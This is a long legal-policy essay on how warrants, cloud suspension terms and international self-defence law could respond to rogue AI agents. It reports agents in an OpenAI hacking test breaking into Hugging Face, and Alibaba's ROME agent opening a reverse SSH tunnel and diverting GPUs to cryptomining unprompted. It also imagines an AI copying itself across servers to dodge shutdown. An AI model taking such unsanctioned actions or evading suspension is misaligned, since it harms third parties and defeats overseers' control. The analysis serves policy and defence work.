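Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet in November 1988. He wanted to show how weak computer security was, and he meant the program to spread without disrupting anyone's work. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. A jury convicted him. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the harm, not just to access the computers.

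In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the word "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as it then stood, applied to the unauthorised access and not to the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, so the court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to crash them.

OpenAI's case differs from Morris's on intent. Morris didn't intend to do damage, but the court said that didn't matter because the relevant intention was to gain access. OpenAI's staff seem to have lacked that intention. They meant the agents to attack targets inside a sealed test, and as far as anyone has shown, none of them meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

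Congress has since rewritten the section, but it still requires a person to have acted intentionally. The first of its three parts, which both FBI affidavits quote, covers anyone who knowingly sends code and intentionally causes damage with it. The other two cover damage that follows from intentional unauthorised access, whether the intruder caused it recklessly or without any fault. The theft offence in the 2021 affidavit also requires intentional access. American courts can convict a company, but normally on the basis of something an employee did and intended.

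A reader of Schneier's blog thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, but recklessness about whether an agent will break in isn't enough, because the statute accepts recklessness in place of intent only for the damage. There is some evidence of recklessness. Staff caught the agents misbehaving on 27 June and restarted the tests on 7 July. The blogger seldo adds, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that the paper introducing ExploitGym, which OpenAI employees helped write, had warned in May that agents look for ways in other than the assigned one. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them didn't count because the model had used a different flaw. Still, exploiting the wrong flaw in a test machine is very different from breaking into another company.

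Other commentators have noted the same difficulty. Saunders, in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, calls the attack "likely a federal crime" but notes that it has no obvious defendant. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the statute would ordinarily prohibit what the agents did if a human had done it. The firm sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm online should be an offence.

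### Whether a judge could still sign

A judge can issue a warrant without anyone being charged, and needs only a fair probability that someone committed the crime. Hugging Face's first theory, on 16 July, implied that an operator wanted the attack, which would have been good grounds for a warrant. Four days later the evidence pointed to an accident, which made those grounds much weaker. The change made no practical difference because OpenAI controlled the agents and turned them off itself.

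Investigators could find it much harder to get a warrant to act against an AI that nobody controls. Suppose an AI agent has infected 500 servers, and investigators think it 60% likely that a person is directing it. A judge would very probably sign a warrant. Then the investigators obtain the operator's records, which show that he asked the agent to summarise some tax rules, and their estimate drops to 5%. The servers are still infected, but the case for a warrant is now weaker. The investigators would also have to show the judge the records, because omitting important facts can invalidate a warrant.

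| What investigators believe | Crime they can point to | Prospects for a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| A person is directing the AI to hack servers | Intentional damage | Good |
| They can't tell whether anyone is directing it | Probably the same | Fairly good |
| The AI hacked the servers against its operator's wishes | None obvious | Doubtful |
| The AI rents servers with money it earned honestly | None | Poor |

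The last row also fails because a server that the AI rents and pays for isn't "damaged without authorization", so condition (B) would not apply even if Congress removed the need for human intent. The hosting company could remove the AI from the server more easily than the FBI could.

Investigators have some ways round the problem. A person may have committed a different crime, such as stealing the model's weights, and the servers might hold evidence of it. Condition (A) isn't limited to computer damage, so it would cover that investigation if the AI was hiding its location. The operator might also have deleted records after learning what the agent had done, which could itself be an offence.

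A civil suit may offer more, because the victim of a careless operator can sue for negligence, which requires no intent, and ask the court to order the infected machines disconnected. The victim could file a John Doe complaint before finding the operator. But "John Doe" stands for a person, and a court might object if the evidence suggested that no such person existed. The Coreflood complaint is a weak precedent here because it alleged fraud and illegal interception, which require human intent.

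New legislation would be the cleanest solution. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australian officials are exploring would give investigators a crime to cite without proof that anyone intended the break-in. In the United States, condition (B) refers specifically to section 1030(a)(5), so Congress would have to add a new offence to that section or have the rule changed as well.

### Borders, owners and reinfection

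The 2021 warrant covered only servers in the United States, and the Volt Typhoon warrant covered only American routers. Operations abroad need other countries' consent and their own legal authority. The French police and the security company Sekoia led the PlugX operation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that the operation had a legal framework for cleaning computers in ten countries. Such operations could not reach copies that an AI kept in countries without these arrangements.

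Owners keep some rights. The government has to make reasonable efforts to notify them, and an owner can ask the court to return property the government took unlawfully. Notice can come late, though. The Volt Typhoon affidavit asked to delay it for up to 60 days, and The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* reports that the government kept the PlugX operation from the public from August to January. Owners can usually undo the changes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* states that owners of the routers the government reset in April 2026 can do this by pressing the reset button. Coreflood's victims could also opt out and keep the malware running. This does little harm to others when the malware steals only from the person who opts out, but an owner who kept a copy of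 a rogue AI would put everyone else at risk.

Reinfection is common. Restarting a router wiped both the Volt Typhoon malware and the FBI's protection against it, leaving the device open to a new infection. Operators can also rebuild. Police took down servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026 and had to act against it again in November.

Sality, which authorities and the security company CrowdStrike disabled after 23 years, may be the botnet most like a rogue AI. Its infected machines passed instructions directly to one another, so it had no central server to seize. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that infections regenerated without "any active effort from the operator". CrowdStrike still found a way to cut the machines off, which is encouraging, but police can't count on having 23 years to stop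 a rogue AI.

### A target that moves faster than a judge

Judges can issue warrants quickly. Rule 41 lets them do so on information given by telephone, and the 2021 order seems to have come as soon as the FBI wanted it. Finding the machines and working out how to clean them safely takes longer. The United States and its allies exposed Volt Typhoon's use of hijacked routers on 24 May 2023, and the FBI acted in December, more than six months later.

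A warrant can also go out of date. The 2021 warrant listed particular web shells, so it would not have covered one that appeared the next day. The Volt Typhoon warrant instead covered any American router that answered a command only the botnet's malware could understand. That kind of description suits an AI that keeps moving because it covers new copies automatically, but a warrant can last only 14 days. The PlugX operation ran from the end of August to 3 January and needed nine warrants, which is consistent with each running for the full 14 days, one after another.

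The greater difficulty is finding a command that a rogue AI would obey. Almost every operation in the table turned the hackers' own remote controls against them. The FBI used the web shells' passwords, and PlugX had a built-in self-delete command. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice took over the hackers' control servers for another Chinese botnet and used them to send disabling commands. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that Coreflood was an old design and that many newer botnets check whether a command comes from their controllers. A rogue AI has no controller and no reason to accept commands. The FBI would need another way into each machine, such as the flaw the AI had used to get in, if the AI had not since patched it.

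## When a cloud provider may suspend a suspicious customer

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet. It controls the machines, so it can stop a program that ignores commands by turning them off or cutting their connections. Its contract with the customer usually allows this on suspicion, without a judge's approval or an identified culprit. If a rogue AI rents the provider's servers or breaks into rented ones, the provider may be the first party able to act against it.

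### How Alibaba's researchers traced an attack to their own agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar tasks. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency.

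The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either a badly configured network control or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs, so it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although they were not part of any task it had been given.

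In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This outgoing connection lets the computer at the other end back in, past a firewall that blocks incoming traffic. The agent also diverted the team's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to cryptocurrency mining. The paper gives no dates or earnings, so readers cannot tell how long it took to attribute the activity to the agent, and they have to rely on the team's account of the logs.

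The firewall alerts identified the servers, but only the customer's training records could identify the agent, and a provider would not normally have those records. The provider would not have needed them to suspend the servers, and a suspension would have stopped the mining whichever of the team's theories was correct.

### What Modal could have seen

The Hugging Face agents worked from a machine at the cloud company Modal. Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that the breach involved a security gap in a customer's code, not a flaw in Modal's own systems. Modal explains in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that the customer had put an application on the open internet that required no login and was designed to run code submitted by anyone. The agents' code stayed inside that customer's container (a sealed-off portion of a machine), and no other customer's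 work was affected.

Modal does not say when it learned of the misuse or whether anything had raised an alert. Much of what OpenAI says the agents did from the container would have left traces in network records. The agents queried other companies' services with exposed credentials, passed requests through short-lived tunnels, and sent results to public text-sharing sites. They also used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network.

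This would not necessarily have looked suspicious, because the application ran a version of CyberGym, a test of hacking skills, and routinely handled unfamiliar code from strangers. A host that suspended every such application would shut down a lot of legitimate security research.

If Modal had suspended this customer on 10 July, the agents would have lost their base a day before they got into Hugging Face. That would probably have only delayed them, because they had other routes to the internet and later sent commands to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

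### What the contracts require

The table compares the standard terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), with a copy of the Google Cloud terms that seems to predate October 2025.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for an immediate suspension | AWS must "reasonably determine" that the use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", or meets another listed ground | Google must reasonably believe that suspension is needed to protect its services or customers, or suspect that an outsider has got into the account, or meet another listed ground |
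| Notice | Given at the moment of suspension | None beforehand; Google explains afterwards if the customer asks |
| Liability for a mistake | Nothing for lost profits or unavailable services; other claims capped at 12 months' payments | Nothing for lost revenue or profits; other claims capped at 12 months' fees |
| Looking at customers' data | Only as needed to run the service or comply with the law | Also allowed when investigating a possible violation of the usage policy |

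AWS revised its agreement in August 2026 but kept the opening words of the suspension clause, according to *AWS may suspend for material breach* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Google has also revised its terms since the version in the table. ConductAtlas (2026) lists September 2026 changes concerning payment, bad faith and termination, but none concerning security suspensions. It also reports that in October Google extended its usage restrictions, including a ban on cryptomining without its approval, to AI agents as defined in its service terms.

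Google's terms also contain a slower procedure. If a customer breaks the usage policy, Google asks them to fix the violation and may suspend the service if they haven't done so within 24 hours. A rogue AI that read the warning would have a day to copy itself elsewhere, and the agents at Hugging Face spread in about half that time. But Google can skip the warning, because another clause allows immediate suspension for breaking the restrictions on use, which require customers to follow the usage policy.

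The liability terms leave the customer with most of the cost of a wrongful suspension. Suppose a shop pays AWS $2,000 a month and loses $500,000 in sales when AWS wrongly suspends it for a week. The cap would limit any claim to $24,000, and the exclusion of lost profits might reduce it to almost nothing. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, and some countries' laws limit such exclusions.

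### How this compares with a warrant

AWS decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough to suspend a customer, whereas a judge with no stake in the case decides whether the FBI has enough evidence for a warrant. One of AWS's grounds for suspension is that the customer's use "could be fraudulent", which is closer to reasonable suspicion than to probable cause. A court would look at whether the decision was reasonable only if the customer sued.

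Unlike a judge, AWS doesn't need evidence of a crime, so it can suspend an account used by a rogue AI even if no person intended a break-in. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, even if a third party did it without permission. The customer therefore can't avoid suspension by showing that the AI disobeyed.

An AI that opened its own account would be in an even weaker position. Customers have to confirm that they can legally enter contracts, and no legal system currently gives an AI that power. A program can make a contract on behalf of its user, but a rogue AI has no such user.

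A low standard of proof for suspension is easier to defend because the provider is only withdrawing its own service and gains no right to search the customer's files or punish anyone. But a suspension can be as damaging as a police seizure to a company that runs entirely on rented servers.

The contracts allow providers to suspend customers but don't require it. Google's terms confer no benefits on third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face could not use them to force Google to act. Providers also earn money from customers that pay on time, and a rogue AI might well be one of them.

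### What a provider can observe without reading customer data

A provider has to measure usage to bill customers, so it knows how many machines an account runs, how busy the processors are, and how much data goes in and out. It can record which addresses a machine contacts, when, and how often. It also sees the commands that create new machines or passwords, the payment details, and complaints from outsiders. It normally can't tell what a program is for, and encryption hides the content of most traffic.

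Most of the signs in the two cases have ordinary explanations.

| What the provider might see | Which agents did it | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A machine probing many internal addresses | ROME | A security scan |
| A lasting connection to an outside computer | ROME | An administrator working from home |
| GPUs busy at odd hours | ROME | A company training a model |
| Traffic to paste sites and tunnelling services | OpenAI's agents, at Modal | A developer testing an application |
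| Code arriving from strangers | OpenAI's agents, at Modal | An application built to accept it |

Cryptocurrency mining is among the easier abuses to spot, because most miners have to keep contacting known mining services. A rogue AI running a copy of itself would be harder to recognise, because its server would have busy GPUs and a steady flow of encrypted requests, like the server of any company that offers a chatbot. A stolen model would also use about as much memory as a lawfully downloaded one of the same size.

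Combinations of signs are more useful than single signs. An account that opened yesterday, rents as many GPUs as it can and immediately downloads hundreds of gigabytes is more suspicious than one that shows only one of these signs. It might still belong to a start-up that has just raised money.

### What US communications law allows

Two federal statutes limit what an American provider can inspect and disclose. One of them, the Wiretap Act, covers communications in transit and lets a provider intercept them where this is a necessary part of running its service or protecting its own rights or property. A provider that inspects traffic from a machine attacking its network has a fairly strong legal basis for doing so. One that read all its customers' traffic in search of a rogue AI would need another justification, such as the customers' consent.

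The Stored Communications Act restricts a provider's disclosure of the data it holds for customers more than the provider's own access to that data. A provider generally can't hand over the contents of a customer's communications without consent or legal process. The exceptions include disclosures to protect the provider's own rights and property, and disclosures to the government about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An AI stealing computing power would probably not count as such an emergency.

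The statute lets a provider give other records, such as the customer's name and login times, to a private company. The provider can give them to the government only if the government obtains a subpoena or court order or an exception applies. A provider could therefore tell a victim which account attacked it more easily than it could tell the FBI, although its own privacy promises might stop it from telling either.

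Police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and to renew this once, while they apply for an order. Without such a request, an AI's files could disappear soon after the provider stopped it. AWS, for example, promises to keep a customer's data for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but not after it terminates an account for cause.

### Legal protection for sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed some of these obstacles. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as hostile addresses and descriptions of an attack method, with each other and with the government, even where other laws would prohibit it. They must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. The act protects them from lawsuits over this sharing and over monitoring their own systems, but not over suspending a customer, so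 a provider that suspends the wrong one still depends on its contract for protection.

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, providers now share warnings without its protection. Many would still share simple facts such as a hostile address, but their lawyers may take longer to approve anything that identifies a customer.

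Delays in warning other providers would matter most if a rogue AI had accounts with several of them. If one provider suspended it without warning the others, the AI would lose only some of its copies and learn that somebody had noticed it.

### Rules on knowing the customer

An AWS account requires a valid email address and form of payment. Banks have to check who their customers are, and the US government has considered similar rules for cloud providers since President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose some in January 2021.

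In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and contact information, and to record the IP addresses they used. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the AI reporting requirement, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

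The rule would have done little to help a provider decide whether to suspend a machine, because that decision depends on what the machine is doing. It could have made it harder for a suspended customer to return under a new name, and easier to find all of one operator's accounts. But a rogue AI could get past the checks by taking over a verified customer's account or paying a person to open one. The proposal would have let the department exempt providers that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse, which suggests its drafters saw monitoring behaviour as a partial substitute for checking identity.

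### Acting fast without shutting down the wrong customer

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which are carrying out serious attacks. Its software flags 90 of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other accounts, or about 1,000 accounts. About 8% of the flagged accounts are attackers. Suspending every flagged account automatically would stop 90 attackers but also cut off about 1,000 innocent customers.

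A complaint from a victim can make it much more likely that a flagged customer is an attacker. If victims have complained about half of the 90 flagged attackers and one in 200 of the 1,000 innocent flagged customers, the complaints point to 45 attackers and five innocent customers. The provider could suspend all 50 and be right 90% of the time. But it would have to wait for victims to notice the attacks, and the victims of AI agents often don't.

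Providers can also act in smaller steps. Blocking a machine's outgoing connections, except to services the customer has approved, would stop a rogue AI from copying itself and leave much of an honest customer's business running. Pausing the machine and saving a copy of its memory would preserve the evidence, and the provider could restart it within minutes if the suspicion proved wrong. A response that does less harm to an innocent party needs less proof, as in the model of retaliation by Baliga and colleagues. A provider might reasonably restrict connections at 10% confidence, pause the machine at 50% and close the account only when it is nearly sure.

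### Where the provider's power runs out

Small hosting companies may have the same rights in their contracts but no staff to exercise them at night or on weekends. The Hugging Face agents were busiest on a Saturday. A small host may also depend on a few large customers and be reluctant to suspend one of them.

Foreign hosts follow their own terms and their own country's laws. Some advertise that they ignore complaints, which is why criminals choose them. Other networks can block all traffic from such a host, but this also cuts off its honest customers and has little effect on an AI that has copied itself elsewhere.

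Hacked machines are a different problem, because the account holder is a victim. Both AWS's and Google's terms allow suspension, but it might turn off a clinic's appointment system to stop an AI that is using the clinic's spare capacity. Warning the owner first is fairer and usually sensible, but it fails if the owner doesn't read the message, or if the AI has taken over the mailbox and reads it instead.

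Privately owned hardware has no cloud provider. The owner's internet provider could cut the connection, but it sees even less than a cloud company does and would also cut off everyone else in the building. If the owner refuses to turn the machine off, police would need a warrant.

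## Self-defence in international law when the attacker is not a state

Warrants and hosting contracts are little help if a rogue AI runs on machines in another country and nobody there will turn them off. The victim's government could break into the servers remotely or, at the extreme, bomb the building. Either would normally violate the other country's rights. International law allows exceptions, but several apply only if another state is to blame.

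Suppose a rogue AI on rented servers in Chile disables hospitals and power stations in Canada, and 60 people die. Chile's government did not send the AI and did not know about it. Under two judgments of the International Court of Justice, Canada would find it hard to hold Chile responsible.

### Nicaragua and effective control

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and the United States withdrew after the International Court of Justice decided that it had jurisdiction. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the court held the United States responsible for what its agents and people under their orders had done, such as mining Nicaragua's ports, but not for the killings and kidnappings that Nicaragua blamed on the contras.

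The United States had largely financed, trained and armed the main contra force. The court held that even a decisive American role in choosing the contras' targets and planning their whole campaign would not have been enough to make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred, because the contras could have committed such abuses without American direction.

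The United States was still responsible for its own dealings with the contras. The CIA had given them a manual that advised "neutralizing" judges and officials. The court found that the United States had encouraged abuses by supplying the manual, but that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts. A government that gave a rogue AI servers or stolen passwords could similarly be responsible for that help without being responsible for everything the AI did.

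Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help another state defend itself, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The United States invoked the right to help another state when it claimed to be defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming rebels.

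In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border qualifies if the scale and effects would make it an armed attack by a regular army, but giving rebels weapons or supplies does not. Twelve of the 15 judges rejected the American claim of self-defence, according to the court's summary of the judgment.

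The AI intrusions of 2026 fell far below this threshold. At Australia's Medicare portal, for example, the agent read unpublished statistics and left a small test file. The hypothetical attack on Canada would probably meet it, because killing 60 people in hospitals would certainly be an armed attack if an army did it.

### Oil Platforms and the question of who fired

On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, claiming that Iran used them as military bases. On 14 April 1988 a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts*, and four days later the navy attacked more platforms. Iran later sued the United States over the attacks on the platforms.

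The United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile. It had no missile fragments, so it relied on satellite pictures of alleged launch sites, expert reports and the testimony of a Kuwaiti officer. The International Court of Justice (2003) found the pictures unclear. The officer gave his statement ten years after the event, and he had seen a missile pass overhead but not its launch or impact. The English version of his statement gave the missile's direction, but the Arabic version did not.

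Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile. The judges said they did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the United States had the burden of proving that Iran was. If the evidence was insufficient, the American case failed.

The evidence about the mine was better. Allied navies had found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines aboard an Iranian ship that American forces had boarded. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq was also laying mines in the Gulf. It rejected the American claim of self-defence for both sets of attacks. The United States paid no compensation, however, because Iran's claim under a trade treaty failed for a different reason.

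Two of the court's remarks about evidence also apply to cyberattacks. Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States three months before the missile hit the tanker, but the judges did not accept the threat as proof that Iran was behind a later attack. They also gave little weight to shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran, because their sources were unknown. Reports that all derive from one source are worth no more as evidence than that source, and news stories about hacking often repeat a single security company's conclusion.

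The United States had acted within days, and the court ruled 16 years after the first strike. Many disputes never reach the court, because it can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In practice, the reaction of allies and critics is a greater risk than a court ruling for a government that strikes on weak evidence.

### How much proof the court wanted

The International Court of Justice did not name a standard of proof in *Oil Platforms*. Judge Rosalyn Higgins wrote in a separate opinion that the judges generally agreed that graver charges require more confidence in the evidence (quoted in *Annexe 4*, a litigant's 2015 submission in another case). *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards in the court's decisions, including the balance of probabilities. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence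 in the International Court of Justice* finds that an unstated standard was taking shape in *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms*, but that a 2005 ruling on Uganda left the matter unclear again.

The serial numbers probably made it more likely than not that Iran had laid the mine, but the court still found them insufficient. This suggests that it required more than a balance of probabilities. The closest American standard is "clear and convincing" evidence. Tsagourias's suggestion of "fully conclusive" evidence, which Lin quoted, would be a higher standard.

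Higgins's principle can conflict with Baliga and colleagues' formula. In their model, the defender needs less confidence when retaliation would do more good. Under Higgins's principle, a state needs more confidence as the accusation becomes more serious, even if waiting would be disastrous. If an AI were spreading quickly, the formula might justify Canada acting on 70% confidence, but Canada could still lose in court under Higgins's principle. The conflict is smaller if Canada relies on one of the other legal grounds that do not require accusing anyone of a grave wrong.

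### When a state is responsible for someone else's acts

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is the standard statement of when a state is responsible for something that happened. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as binding custom. The table applies four of the articles to the AI in Chile.

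| Article | A state is responsible when | Is Chile responsible for the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One of its own organs, such as its army, acted | Only if a Chilean agency launched it |
| 7 | An organ acted in its official role but exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions | Probably, if the agency launched it and lost control |
| 8 | A person or group acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control | No, because nobody controls the AI |
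| 11 | It acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | Only if Chile publicly embraces the attack |

An AI that escapes from an army is the easiest case for attribution. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that governments have strong reasons to build such agents and to deploy them before testing them fully. Some governments might want an agent that would retaliate even if an enemy had destroyed them. An escaped agent would not stop for lack of fuel, as a vehicle would. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that if a state organ fielded the system, it doesn't matter under Article 4 what carried out the individual action. A state could therefore be responsible for a rogue AI even while trying to stop it.

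Article 8 applies to the harder cases, which begin with a company or a private person. It refers to a "person or group of persons", and an AI is neither. A lawyer could get round this by treating the AI as a tool and asking who used it. That works while somebody is using the AI, but once the AI has escaped, the last human decision may have been to give it a harmless task.

Lawyers sometimes propose a looser test than effective control. In Duško Tadić's 1999 appeal, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control" when deciding whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. A state has overall control if it finances or equips an organised armed group and helps plan its general military activity, even if it gives no orders about particular operations. The International Law Commission's commentary nevertheless follows *Nicaragua*, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as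 AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use the Tadić test to decide whether a state was responsible.

The choice of test would matter if a government sheltered a hostile AI, gave it computing power and discussed targets with it. That might amount to overall control but not to effective control of each attack. If nobody influences the AI's actions, the two tests give the same answer, because no state has control of either kind.

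Article 11 covers a government that takes advantage of an attack it did not start. After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the state. If Chile's president refused to disconnect the servers and declared that the AI was now serving Chile, Canada could use the same argument, but it could not do so if Chile's government were pleased about the attack and said nothing.

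### Whether an armed attack needs a state behind it

If Chile is not responsible, Canada could claim to be defending itself against the AI rather than Chile. Lawyers have argued for 25 years about a similar claim concerning terrorists.

Article 51 does not specify who has to commit the armed attack. Stahn accepts in *Save in the Common Interest* that this wording can be read to allow self-defence against groups that are not states. This interpretation spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The day after those attacks, the UN Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution that blamed no state. In October 2001 the United States and Britain began bombing Afghanistan, where the Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda.

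In September 2014 the United States and its allies began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without Syria's permission. Iraq, which the group was attacking from Syrian territory, had asked for help. The United States told the Security Council that a state may use force in such cases when the government of the territory is "unwilling or unable" to prevent the attacks. Several allies made the same argument, while others said only that Syria did not control the area.

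The International Court of Justice has suggested that the right of self-defence applies only to attacks by states. In a 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank, it described Article 51 of the UN Charter as concerning an armed attack "by one State against another State". In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim that it was defending itself when it sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the rebels who had attacked Uganda were not acting for the Congolese government. But the court said it did not need to decide in that case whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, and the question is still open.

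O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019) say the debate is often oversimplified as "restrictivists" against "expansionists". Marxsen and Peters, in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, sum up a book whose three main contributors reached three different answers. One of them, Dire Tladi, holds that using force on the territory of an "innocent" state is unlawful. Morgan argues in an Oxford doctoral thesis that customary law now recognises a right of self-defence against non-state groups, limited by necessity and proportionality. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, argue that a few mostly Western governments have not changed the law, because the unwilling-or-unable test lacks consistent and widespread support.

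Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, takes the position most favourable to Canada. He treats an armed attack as a factual occurrence that triggers the right of self-defence. On that view, Canada would have to show what happened and where it came from, but not that a state had sent the AI. However, Tsagourias was writing about armed groups, and a critic could reply that his argument does not extend to an AI, because even al-Qaeda consisted of people with intentions.

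Intention could also matter because an armed attack may have to be aimed at the victim state. In *Oil Platforms*, the judges noted that the missile could not have been aimed at the particular ship it hit, and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American vessels. Under such a requirement, an AI that breaks into every hospital with the same software flaw has not clearly attacked Canada. Many lawyers doubt the court meant to set this requirement, and it would be strange to apply it to a case with 60 deaths.

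The unwilling-or-unable test fits the Chilean case poorly, even if it is good law. Chile could cut the power to a data centre within hours if Canada sent the address and some evidence, whereas Syria had no comparably quick way to stop the Islamic State. Canada would normally have to ask first, and most governments would agree to the request. The test is more relevant to a country in civil war, or to one that suspects the request is a pretext. An AI with copies in 12 countries would require 12 such requests, and it would survive until the slowest government acted.

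### What the Tallinn Manual's experts thought

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) says that a cyber operation can be an armed attack, depending on its scale and effects. An operation that kills people or destroys a lot of property qualifies. The manual's experts disagreed about operations that cause severe economic harm without physical damage, such as crashing a stock exchange.

A majority of the experts thought that a non-state group can commit an armed attack without a state's involvement. Most also accepted the use of force on the territory of a state that is unwilling or unable to stop the group, provided nothing else would work and, normally, the victim had first given that state a chance to act. A minority rejected both positions. The experts were divided on whether a person acting alone could commit an armed attack. Schmitt and Watts, drawing on the experts' work on the manual's first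 edition, discuss hacker groups, criminals and terrorists, all of whom are people.

Nobody involved had to consider software that no one controls. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* finds a similar uncertainty in the manual's rules for war, which treat a cyber operation as an "attack" if it can be expected to injure people or damage objects. The paper regards it as unsettled whether an operation that an AI started would qualify if no human selected the target. This term is narrower than "armed attack" in Article 51, so deciding whether such an operation is an "attack" would not settle whether it is an "armed attack".

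### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

Canada may be able to hold Chile responsible for Chile's own inaction, whoever launched the AI. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

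Britain had also swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, claiming a right to do so to secure evidence. The court rejected that claim in the same judgment and later cited the ruling in *Nicaragua*. If Canadian investigators secretly copied the Chilean servers to find out who was behind the AI, Chile could make the same complaint as Albania.

Rules 6 and 7 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* apply the duty of "due diligence" to cyber operations. A state that knows of a harmful cyber operation on its territory must take feasible measures to stop it if the operation has serious consequences for another state. The manual's experts did not think a state must monitor all its networks for such operations. Britain has questioned whether due diligence is yet a binding rule for cyberspace.

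The duty begins only when the state knows or, in the view of most of the experts, should have known. A message from Canada giving the address of the data centre would therefore serve as a request for help and trigger the duty, even if it did not name a culprit.

### Countermeasures

If Chile ignored the message, Canada could take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state, and that a victim may use temporarily to make that state comply with the law. The International Law Commission sets several conditions:

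- The target must be a state that is responsible for a wrongful act.
- The measures must not involve force, and must be proportionate to the injury.
- The victim must first call on the other state to comply, give notice of the measures and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights.
- The victim must stop once the other state complies.

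Canada could not take countermeasures against the AI, because the AI has no obligations under international law. It might justify breaking into the Chilean servers to shut the AI down, but only by proving that Chile had failed in its duty. If Chile had not known about the AI, or was doing all it could, Canada would have broken the law, because a state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of being wrong.

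Suppose Canada is 95% sure that the AI is on the servers but only 40% sure that Chilean officials read Canada's message. It then has strong evidence for a shutdown but weak evidence for a countermeasure. OpenAI's unread email to Services Australia shows how easily officials could miss such a message.

### Necessity

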